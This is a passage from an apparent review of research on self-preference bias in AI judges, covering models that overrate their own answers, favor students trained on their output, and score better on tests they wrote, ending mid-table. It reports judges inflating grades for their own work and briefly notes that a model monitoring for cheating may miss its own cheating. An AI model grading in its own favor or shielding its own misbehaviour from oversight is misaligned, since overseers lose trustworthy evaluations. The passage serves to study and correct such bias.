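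In a simulated example from the paper, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other. If the other answer's human score rises to 0.8, the judge gives it 0.64, almost the same as its own. The judge would then look fair to anyone who didn't have the human scores.

The researchers collected answers from nine models to 596 prompts, a mix of open-ended questions and summaries. The models were three Claude, two GPT, two Llama 3 and two Mistral models, all from 2024 or earlier. Three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on the relevant qualities, and the average served as the human score. The nine models then scored the same answers.

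GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Two older Claude models had almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favored other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Most models showed more self-bias on open-ended questions than on summaries. This fits Roytburg and colleagues' finding that evidence of self-preference on news summaries disappears under a proper control.

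The biases were small in absolute terms. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so even a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

With scores bunched this closely, the result depends on how well the human ratings capture small differences in quality. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but chance agreement is more likely when nearly everything gets a high mark. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, averaged only 0.28. If GPT-4o's answers were better than the raters noticed, the regression would count the difference as self-bias.

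The researchers' best reply to this objection is a second analysis, in which they replaced the human ratings with average scores from models outside the judge's family and found a similar pattern. Adding a term for answer length also changed almost nothing. The pattern could still come from some other preference that a model applies both when it writes and when it judges.

### Scores and rankings from newer judges

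*The Judge Is Not Impartial* covers much newer models and shows how far a score and a ranking can disagree. Eight models answered 620 questions that US physicians had submitted to OpenEvidence, a medical search service. Each model then scored all eight unlabeled answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five qualities and ranked them from best to worst. The table compares each judge's verdict on its own answer with the average verdict of the other seven judges on that answer.

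| Judge | Extra points for its own answer | Places higher it ranks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +0.67 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | +0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.55 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.09 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.32 |

Terra placed its own answer above 94% of the competition, which makes it one of the two most biased judges by rank. Its raw scores make it look like the harshest critic of its own work, probably because it gives everyone low scores. The raw score comparison mixes strictness with self-bias because it has no equivalent of δ_j, the leniency term in *Play Favorites*.

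Ranks avoid that problem but limit how large a bias can be measured. The other judges already gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could raise them by at most about one place on average, and it ranked them first almost every time. Its measured bias of 0.97 places is close to that limit.

The average bias across all eight judges was 1.22 places. It was 1.26 when the researchers removed the five scoring criteria and asked only for a ranking on 100 of the questions, so the rubric neither caused nor removed the bias. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the average was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

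Each of the eight current judges in the study rated its own answers higher than the other judges rated them. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which rankings are more accurate.

### How much judge uncertainty can explain

Roytburg and colleagues found that most of the self-preference in earlier head-to-head tests came from judges that struggled with the question and were about as generous to another model's wrong answer. They also object that *Play Favorites* doesn't separate harmful self-preference from the legitimate kind. That objection is weaker for numerical scores than for votes, because a biased judge's vote for the better answer is still correct, while an inflated score is an error even when the answer is good.

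A more serious problem is that the regression in *Play Favorites* adjusts for a judge's general skill but not for whether the judge could answer a particular question. A judge's own wrong answers are all on questions it got wrong, while many of the other models' wrong answers are on questions it got right, where it will catch errors more easily. The regression would count this difference as self-bias even if authorship had no effect.

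The code results are harder to explain this way because GPT-5 favored its own programs even on tests that it and the other model had both failed. It also wasn't just guessing, since it caught about 98% of unrelated models' failures. The slight ratios on IFEval fit the skeptical view better.

Uncertainty also can't explain why all eight judges moved their own answers up in the medical rankings. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 out of 8 on average. That would raise the two Qwen models, whose answers the judges ranked last, but lower Claude Opus 5 by about two and a half places.

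Roytburg and colleagues suggest that future studies of subjective tasks use rubrics, which would show where two inferior answers fall short. Pombal and colleagues do nearly this on HealthBench, keeping only criteria that the panel said both GPT-5 and another model had failed. On those criteria, GPT-5 was still 1.46 times as likely to pass its own answer as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 1.44 times as likely to pass its own as Qwen3 235B's.

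However, two answers can fail the same criterion in different ways, and two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. GPT-5 may miss a bug in its own program because it misunderstands the problem the same way when writing the program and when evaluating it. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to show GPT-5 another model's program with the same bug.

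## Experiments on why judges favor their own text

A judge might favor its own answer because the wording is familiar, it recognizes the answer as its own, a label names it as the author, or it agrees with what the answer says. Most studies so far measured the preference without changing any of these factors. To find a cause, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others constant. If the preference then shrinks, the same change might also work as a fix.

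### Familiar text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor any text they find predictable, and that a judge's own text is simply the most predictable of all. The usual measure is perplexity. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the text before it, and

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p over the tokens)

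A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Text usually has a low perplexity for the model that wrote it.

The researchers had six early open models judge 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, each with two answers and a human vote. They grouped the answer pairs by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six models favored the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than the human voters did. For those four, authorship made little difference among pairs with the same perplexity gap.

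This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers didn't change the perplexity of any answer. Predictable text may also be clearer or deal with subjects that the judge understands better. They also couldn't get perplexities for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference of the eight judges they measured.

GPT-4's high bias score is doubtful. It agreed with 94.5% of the human votes for its own answers and 42.5% of the votes against them, and the researchers took the difference, 52 points, as its bias. But a fair judge can score even higher. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 comparisons and people vote for the wrong answer 10% of the time. They will vote against GPT-4 140 times, and 95 of those votes will be mistakes. A judge that always picked the better answer would then agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and 32% of the votes against it, so its bias by the same measure would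 be 67 points.

Later evidence on perplexity is mixed. Awuni and colleagues found that answers from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family bonus by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds. In an otherwise even match, that would lower the related model's win rate from 57% to 53%. They call the 61% descriptive because a third factor could make a related model's text both easier for the judge to predict and more appealing to it. They also measured perplexity on only the first 400 characters of each answer.

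Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a judge finds a text. If judges favored their own outputs only because they found them more predictable, the bias should disappear within such a group. Among the quarter of outputs that the judges found most predictable, the self-preference ratio was close to 1, which means no bias, on simple instructions (0.94) and medical answers (1.03). On code it was 1.48, so perplexity doesn't seem to explain the bias there, although a judge's own programs may still be more predictable than the rest of the group.

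A related bias also remains under this kind of control. *Fairness or Fluency* (2026) reports that the judge M-Prometheus-14B was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one, even when the difference in perplexity was the same.

Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight on texts it finds highly predictable, but didn't test this. Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality. Replacing a few words with synonyms comes close to this, though the researchers who tried it were studying self-recognition.

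### Recognition and small changes in wording

Panickssery and colleagues found that training GPT-3.5 to recognize its own summaries also made it prefer them. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues got a similar result with three newer open models. After being trained to identify their own text, the models chose it more often, by a median of 25 percentage points, when asked which of two answers was better. As with GPT-3.5, this could be because the recognition and preference questions were worded almost identically. But the training could also increase self-preference when the models ranked answers on AlpacaEval, where the task looks quite different.

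Pombal and colleagues provide correlational evidence from untrained judges. On code, judges had a self-preference ratio of 1.88 for their own programs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they did not. However, a judge may be more likely to claim a program it already considers good, so the favorable opinion could be causing the identification.

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make it harder for judges to recognize their own text. They had models answer multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and give a short reason for each choice. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. They kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer and dropped any verdict that changed when the answers swapped places.

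Next, a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges. The first two columns show how often the judge correctly chose the rival's answer when its own was wrong.

| Judge | Chooses the correct rival, original | With two synonyms | Recognizes its own answer, original | With two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
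| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The change helped every judge, but not by much. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Lower quality in the altered answers probably doesn't explain the improvement. Judges changed their votes more when the altered answer was their own than when it came from another model. Thirty human annotators also showed no detectable preference in 2,500 comparisons between original and altered answers.

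It is less clear that the improvement came from reduced recognition. Mistral Small gained the most, 6.7 points, but it almost never recognized its own answers to begin with, and its recognition rate fell by only about one point. Synonyms chosen by another model probably also make the text less predictable to the judge, so reduced familiarity could explain the improvement equally well.

The synonyms also affected cases where the judge was right to vote for its own answer. When Mahbub and Feng included these cases, overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest drop, 2.8%. They changed only the judge's answer, and say that the effect of changing both answers is unexplored. A benchmark would presumably have to change every contestant's answers, since changing only one model's text could introduce new unfairness.

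The same approach had larger effects on code. A third model rewrote programs by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different programming style, and the researchers checked that each new version's output matched the original's on the available tests. When Llama 3.3's own program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, Llama 3.3 chose correctly 23% of the time before the rewrite and 55% after it. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only about 22 such cases. Recognition again explains little of the change, since Llama 3.3 identified its own program in about 14% of these cases both before and after the rewrite.

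### Why self-preference returned under paraphrase

If a judge favors its own style, that preference should disappear when both answers are in that style. To test this, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer while keeping its meaning. Self-recognition increased, and so did the judge's preference for its own wrong answers.

Their explanation is that the two answers still disagreed. For example, one gave B as the correct option and the other gave C. With the difference in style gone, the judge picked the answer it agreed with and also identified that answer as its own, which fits the shared-mistakes model.

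The result is hard to explain if familiarity is the main cause, because paraphrasing should then have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge and therefore more attractive. However, the judge had to restate an argument it disagreed with, and may have weakened it.

To see whether style still mattered, the researchers attached the rival's reasoning to the judge's wrong choice and had the judge write reasoning for the rival's correct choice. The three stronger judges then moved toward the correct answer, whose reasoning was now in their own words. The two weaker judges became less accurate. Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong judges sometimes favor their own wording over their own opinion. But strong models may also write better arguments, which would make the correct answer more convincing whether or not the judge recognized its own writing.

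Other rewriting experiments have been more successful. The review *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting both answers into one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. Mahbub and Feng had the judge rewrite only the rival's answer, which may explain some of the difference. The type of question may matter too, since another study cited in the review found self-preference with prompts about style but none with prompts about facts in supplied documents.

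So wording affects the judge's votes, but removing differences in wording can't resolve a disagreement about the answer. Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating self-preference completely would require a judge whose decisions don't depend on its own beliefs about what is correct.

### Labels that name the author

Researchers can change a label without changing the answer, which makes labels much easier to vary than style. Chae and colleagues used the sets of story elements described earlier, for which each model picked 20 items from a list of 200. For each of ten judges, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same without labels. The judge then scored each selection separately from 1 to 7, with three repetitions under each of two labels. One label described the selection as "your own selection" and the other as the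 work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average. Neither who actually made the selection nor whether the label was true had a significant effect. The table shows how much each label changed a judge's average score compared with no label.

| Judge | Labeled as its own | Labeled as another model's | Gap |
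|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

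All ten judges scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro significantly changed scores only under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered scores under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but less under "own".

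This is the clearest causal evidence in this part of the literature, because each judge scored the same selection under both labels. Because the task is unusual, Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, which another model had first rewritten to reduce differences in style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. So the label has a smaller effect on ordinary text and doesn't always raise scores.

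Other studies also find that attribution matters. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) told models either their true identity or that they were a rival, then used word-association tests to see which identity they favored. It concludes that self-preference depends on which model a system takes itself to be. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models can grade an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own.

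Removing the label removes its effect, so deleting it is an easy fix wherever a pipeline tells a judge which work is its own. Chae and colleagues give the example of self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and revises its own drafts. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) reports that hiding who wrote each response also made debates among several models more trustworthy.

### Adjusting the judge's activations

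Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, left the text alone and changed the judge. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the later layers use. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at one layer. The simplest way to make such a vector is to subtract averages:

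steering vector = average activation in unbiased verdicts − average activation in biased verdicts

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other families supplied the gold labels. A vote for the judge's own summary counted as biased if the panel preferred GPT-3.5's. The researchers also made a second kind of vector by optimizing its numbers to reverse biased votes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the judge on the panel's choices.

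The table shows the percentage of votes that each method changed. An ideal method would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the other two. The two vectors come from tests in which the judge didn't know who had written which summary.

| Method | Undeserved votes for itself | Deserved votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97 | 87 | 23 |
| Optimized vector | 97 | 47 | 50 |
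| Fine-tuning | 49 | 11 | 8 |

The averaged vector reversed nearly all the undeserved votes, but it also reversed most of the deserved ones. A vector that pushed the judge toward the other summary would have much the same effect. The optimized vector reversed fewer of the deserved votes, but it reversed half of the correct votes for GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning fixed fewer errors, but it was the only method that left most correct votes unchanged.

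Warning the judge in writing about its own bias corrected none of its undeserved votes for itself. The paper also reports that the warning changed 88% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5 and all of the judge's deserved votes for its own summary. That is hard to believe, because the judge would have had to keep every undeserved vote for itself while abandoning every deserved one. The two figures may instead be the shares of votes that stayed the same.

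The gold labels are a more basic problem. Human reviewers agreed with the panel on 80.2% of all the verdicts they checked, but on only 43.8% of those labeled as biased, which were the ones the vectors were meant to correct. Some of the 97% may therefore have been good verdicts that steering made worse.

The experiment shows that changing one layer can control the judge's votes, but not that the vector represents authorship, or even self-preference. A useful check would be to apply the same vector while the judge compares two summaries by other models. If many of those votes changed too, the vector's effect would not be limited to comparisons involving the judge's own text.

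### Whether hiding authorship is enough

Labels have the strongest experimental support as a cause of bias, but they can't explain most of the self-preference in earlier sections, because most of those judges never saw a label. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* tested the effect of labels on a sample of 200 of its medical questions. On average, the eight judges ranked their own answers 1.24 places higher than the other judges did when the authors were hidden, and 1.15 places higher when every answer carried its author's name. Hiding the names therefore didn't remove the bias, and may have increased it slightly.

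This seems to conflict with the label experiment, in which the word "own" consistently raised scores. One possible reason is that the medical study used model names, and a judge labeled GPT-5.6 Sol may not identify that name as its own. The judges also saw all eight answers together, and may have relied less on the labels than a judge that sees a single selection.

Experiments also support wording as a cause, since changing two words or the style of a program altered the verdicts. They don't show whether the judge recognized its own text or just found it familiar. Training experiments support recognition as a cause, at least in models trained to recognize their own text, while the evidence for perplexity is still correlational. The paraphrase experiment suggests that judges also favor answers they agree with, and hiding the author can't remove that preference.

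Disguising the text could also harm an alignment evaluation, because a judge looking for deception may need the exact words the model used. A paraphrase could soften a lie or turn a vague statement into a false one. Mahbub and Feng warn that a model monitoring for cheating may miss it when the same model is doing the cheating, though they didn't test this. Their first recommendation for judging in general is not to use the model under evaluation as a judge.

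## Judges grading models trained on their own output

A rule against self-judging still lets a judge grade a model trained on the judge's output. Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage (ICLR 2026) found that two judge models can each prefer the student model trained on their own output. The study's measure shows that the judges disagree, but not which one is wrong.

### Three teachers that also judge

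Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained student models on each teacher's answers, using separate copies of the smaller Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. They chose versions without any chat training so that no other model's style would already be present. For each pair of students with the same starting model, the teachers compared the two students' answers to the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval prompts.

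The preference leakage score uses the verdicts of the two teachers whose students are competing. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A_i be the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. Then

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j]

Suppose judge i gives its own student a 60% win rate against judge j's student, and judge j gives judge i's student 45%. If there are no ties, judge j's student gets 55% from judge j and 40% from judge i. The averages are 52.5% for judge i's student and 47.5% for judge j's. Judge i's 60% is 14.3% above the first average and judge j's 55% is 15.8% above the second, so the score, which is the mean of the two, is about 15%. When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which here is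 15 (60 − 45).

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave the same student 36.8%. These win rates produce a score of 18.4%. If the student's true win rate is halfway between the two, each judge favored its own student by about 9 percentage points, or 0.37 in log-odds. That is slightly more than the 0.27 to 0.30 that Awuni and colleagues found for judges from the contestant's family.

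### Large scores for some pairs of judges and none for others

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge. These are the scores in percent:

| Judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7 | 18.4 | 37.1 | 18.6 |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1 | 19.8 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 16.5 | 7.1 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
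| GPT-4o and Claude | 12.2 | 8.6 | 13.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama and Claude | −4.4 | −2.6 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

All three pairs that include Gemini have high scores, while Llama shows almost no leakage when paired with GPT-4o or Claude. One explanation is that Gemini favors its students strongly and Llama hardly at all. A small comparison with human judgments is consistent with this. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and measured against their majority vote, Gemini was the most biased toward its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. With 100 questions, though, a win rate has a standard error of about 5 points.

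The other explanation is that GPT-4o and Llama prefer similar styles. If both prefer the style that GPT-4o's student learned, they will pick the same winner and the score will be near zero, even though GPT-4o is favoring its own student. A low score therefore doesn't show that either judge is unbiased.

The large scores are unlikely to be due to chance. Resampling the Arena-Hard prompts gave statistically significant results for both of the original Gemini pairs with both students, and three repetitions of the Mistral experiment gave similar numbers. The exact values are less certain. Rewording the judge's instructions raised the GPT-4o and Gemini score on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%, and the paper gives two different figures for Llama and Gemini with the Mistral student, 13.1% and 7.4%. The effect also appeared with Chinese training data and prompts, where the GPT-4o and Gemini score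 averaged 32.1% with a Qwen3 8B student, compared with 25.7% in English.

### How close the judge is to the training data

Li and colleagues also tested looser relationships between the judge and the training data, again using the Mistral models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini outputs.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
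| Inheritance, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the judge's answers were used to train one Mistral model, and that model's new answers were used to train a second, so the final student was never trained directly on the judge's text. The average score was only slightly lower than for direct students. It was lower on Arena-Hard but higher on AlpacaEval, so the order of the first three rows means little.

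In the same-series test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the different-series test, the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Li and colleagues attribute the drop, to 2.8%, to these judges being less closely related to the students' teachers. But these judges are also less capable, and two judges that often vote at random will both find the match roughly even, so part of the drop may come from poor judging. A better test would use equally capable judges from a different series in the same model family, if any exist.

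The training method matters at least as much as how closely the models are related. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's answers token by token, gave an average score of 23.6%. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the student on pairs of responses, making the one marked as better more likely relative to the other. Here the students had first trained on human-written answers and the teacher only picked the better response in each pair, which gave a score of 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without changing the student's weights, gave −2.7%.

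A student model seems to pick up much more of its teacher's preferences by copying the teacher's text than by learning from the teacher's choices, though choices can still transmit some. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a judge with a hidden trait, such as a fondness for elephants, passes that trait to a student through scores alone.

Developers usually mix training data from several sources. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's text with human-written answers or answers from other models, the leakage score rose and fell with the teacher's share. They tested shares from 10% to 70% and found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

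They also report that smaller students show more leakage, perhaps because a small model picks up little beyond surface habits such as formatting. The trend is weak. Among Llama 3 students, the average score falls from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. Among Qwen2.5 students, it peaks at 35.4% at 3 billion, compared with 31.1% at half a billion and 27.9% at 14 billion.

### Traces the judge doesn't recognize

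The teachers were poor at identifying their students. When shown answers by two students and asked which one had trained on its data, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the students' answers do differ recognizably, because BERT, a small and much older language model, learned to sort the answers of the three students with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The comparison is uneven, since BERT trained on labeled examples and the teachers had none, but the result suggests that a judge can favor its student without knowing which answer is the student's.

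A judge may favor a model trained on its output because the text is familiar, rather than because it recognizes the text as its own. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different data and measured how predictable each copy's answers were to the original model. The average perplexity was 1.26 for the copy trained on Llama's own text, 1.38 for the one trained on text from four models, and 2.68 for the one trained on human writing. A student trained on one model's text thus produces text that is highly predictable to that model, at least when student and teacher start out identical. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't have the original model grade these copies.

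To find out which features of the text matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
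| Formatting removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

For GPT-4o and Gemini, removing style cut the score almost in half. Wording accounts for a drop of more than 6 points for the same pair, although Li and colleagues describe its effect as minor, which fits the Llama and Gemini results. At least half of the leakage remains after any single change. That remainder could come from the other surface features or from the content of the answers.

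The content of the answers matters most for alignment grades, because a student might pick up its teacher's values as well as its formatting. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) tested this with pairs of teachers trained to lean toward the opinions of different demographic groups. The teachers labeled ordinary task data that contained no opinion questions, and students trained on the labels still moved toward their own teacher's views. This happened for every teacher, dataset and student model in the study, although the strength varied. A judge that shares those values might then fail to penalize behavior that reflects them. The experiment measured the students' opinions but didn't use the teachers as judges.

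Li and colleagues come closest to examining how judges grade values when they sort the judges' stated reasons by topic. Leakage was higher when the reasons concerned fairness and responsibility than when they concerned completeness. The fairness and responsibility category includes whether an answer considers risks and consequences. GPT-4o did the sorting, so this is only a rough indication.

### A disagreement without a referee

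The leakage score has no gold label. When GPT-4o gives its student 55.1% and Gemini gives it 36.8%, the correct figure could be either of these or some other number. If it is 36.8%, GPT-4o is responsible for the whole gap. The third teacher judged the same pair of students and could have provided a rough check, but the formula leaves out its scores.

The score can be positive even when neither judge favors either student. Suppose judge i picks at random, so its own student gets 50%, and judge j is perfectly accurate and gives that student the 40% it deserves. The score is then about 10%. If the student deserves 60% instead, the score is about −10%. Errors like these should partly cancel across many pairs, so they probably don't explain the consistently high Gemini scores, but they make any single score hard to interpret.

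A difference in the judges' preferences is harder to rule out. Suppose Gemini favors answers with headings and short lists, writes that way itself, and its student learns the format from Gemini's output. Gemini's score for the student would be the same whether or not readers share this preference. If they do, the score is right and GPT-4o's is too low, but if they don't care about the format, Gemini is overrating its student.

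Li and colleagues also built a dataset with human verdicts, mainly to compare possible fixes. On this dataset, GPT-4's mistakes favored the related model by 17.8 percentage points. It is unclear how much of this is due to leakage. According to the appendix, each pair had one answer by GPT-4 and one by a student such as Vicuna. If so, GPT-4 was partly judging itself. The measure is also equivalent to the one Wataoka and colleagues used, which can make even a fair judge look biased.

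The evidence from real leaderboards is thinner still. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of four models among the 41 that appear on both AlpacaEval and the human-voted Chatbot Arena. GPT-4, the judge, ranked one place higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena. Three sizes of Vicuna, a chatbot trained on output from OpenAI's GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher. They conclude that leakage has a greater impact than self-preference. But the Vicuna average reflects a total of four places across three closely related models, and GPT-4 had little room to rise because it was already near the top. Neither shift can be called large without a figure for how far models with no tie to GPT-4 usually move between the two rankings.

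### A later test that found no consistent leakage

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for leakage with much newer models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 examples of coaching for dental hygiene students. The researchers trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on about 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of these examples, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the trained models on 200 new cases. They reasoned that if Claude favored models trained on Claude's text, its scores for both small models should rise further above GPT's as the amount of that text grew.

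On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen student but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite student. Of the 14 combinations of student and metric, three changed significantly in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction. No metric changed as predicted for both students.

This is evidence against a strong effect that grows with the data, but it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues. A student may absorb most of Claude's style from the first 1,000 examples, which would leave little to add later. No student was trained on another model's text, so a constant bonus from Claude would look like ordinary leniency. The judge was also a newer version of the model that wrote the data, a less close relationship for which Li and colleagues found smaller scores. No expert graded the answers, so the study can't show whether Claude or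 GPT was more accurate.

Claude could also have influenced the scores because both judges graded correctness and completeness against Claude's own answer to each case. A student that writes like Claude could gain from this under any judge. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small models that summarize and label articles, avoids this problem by having the judges check against the original article instead of the teacher's answer. Its three judges also come from outside the teacher's and student's model families.

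Some researchers now use a judge that is separate from the model that supplied the training scores, but don't measure how much preference leakage this prevents. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories by how well they reflect a culture. A Llama model supplied the training scores and a Yi model graded the final rankings. They call the result leakage-free, but they didn't have the Llama model grade the same rankings, which would have been necessary to show how much leakage they avoided.

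### Tests written by a contestant

A model can also influence its own grade by writing the test. Developers increasingly use models to generate benchmarks because human-written ones are slow to make and soon become too easy.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models each write a math test and a test of language understanding, including the answer keys, and then take all of them. Since some tests are harder than others, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of the group. They then compared this ratio with the same ratio on an established human-written test:

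self-bias = relative accuracy on its own test − relative accuracy on the human-written test

The average was 0.103 for math and 0.058 for language. So a model that is 10% more accurate than the group on the human-written math test would be about 20% more accurate on a math test it wrote itself.

Answers here are marked right or wrong against a key, so a judge's taste plays no part. The bias comes mainly from mistakes in the key. When the researchers kept the human-written math questions and replaced only the key with the model's own answers, the bias was 0.092. Using the model's questions with an independent key and neutral phrasing gave 0.025, which suggests that models write somewhat more questions in areas they are good at. Having the model rephrase human-written questions gave 0.021. These effects overlap, so they add up to more than the total. OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for the human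 who would have rephrased and answered the model-written questions, so the order of the two smaller causes is less certain.

The shared-mistakes model also applies here, with the answer key in place of the judge. Checking the key against other models' answers should help. Yuan and colleagues included this check in a procedure in which several models write, rephrase and check the questions together. The procedure reduced the self-bias to nearly zero and raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833.

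When there is no answer key, the model that writes the test may also grade it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied this with translation in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with little training data. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them ranked the translations. On average across the four languages, each model ranked its own translations first.

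The researchers subtracted the rank each model gave itself from the average rank it received on the other two models' tests. They repeated the comparison with a separate translation-scoring program as the grader, so the contestant wrote the texts but did not assign the grades.

| Model | Places gained by writing the test | Places gained by writing and grading it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
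| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
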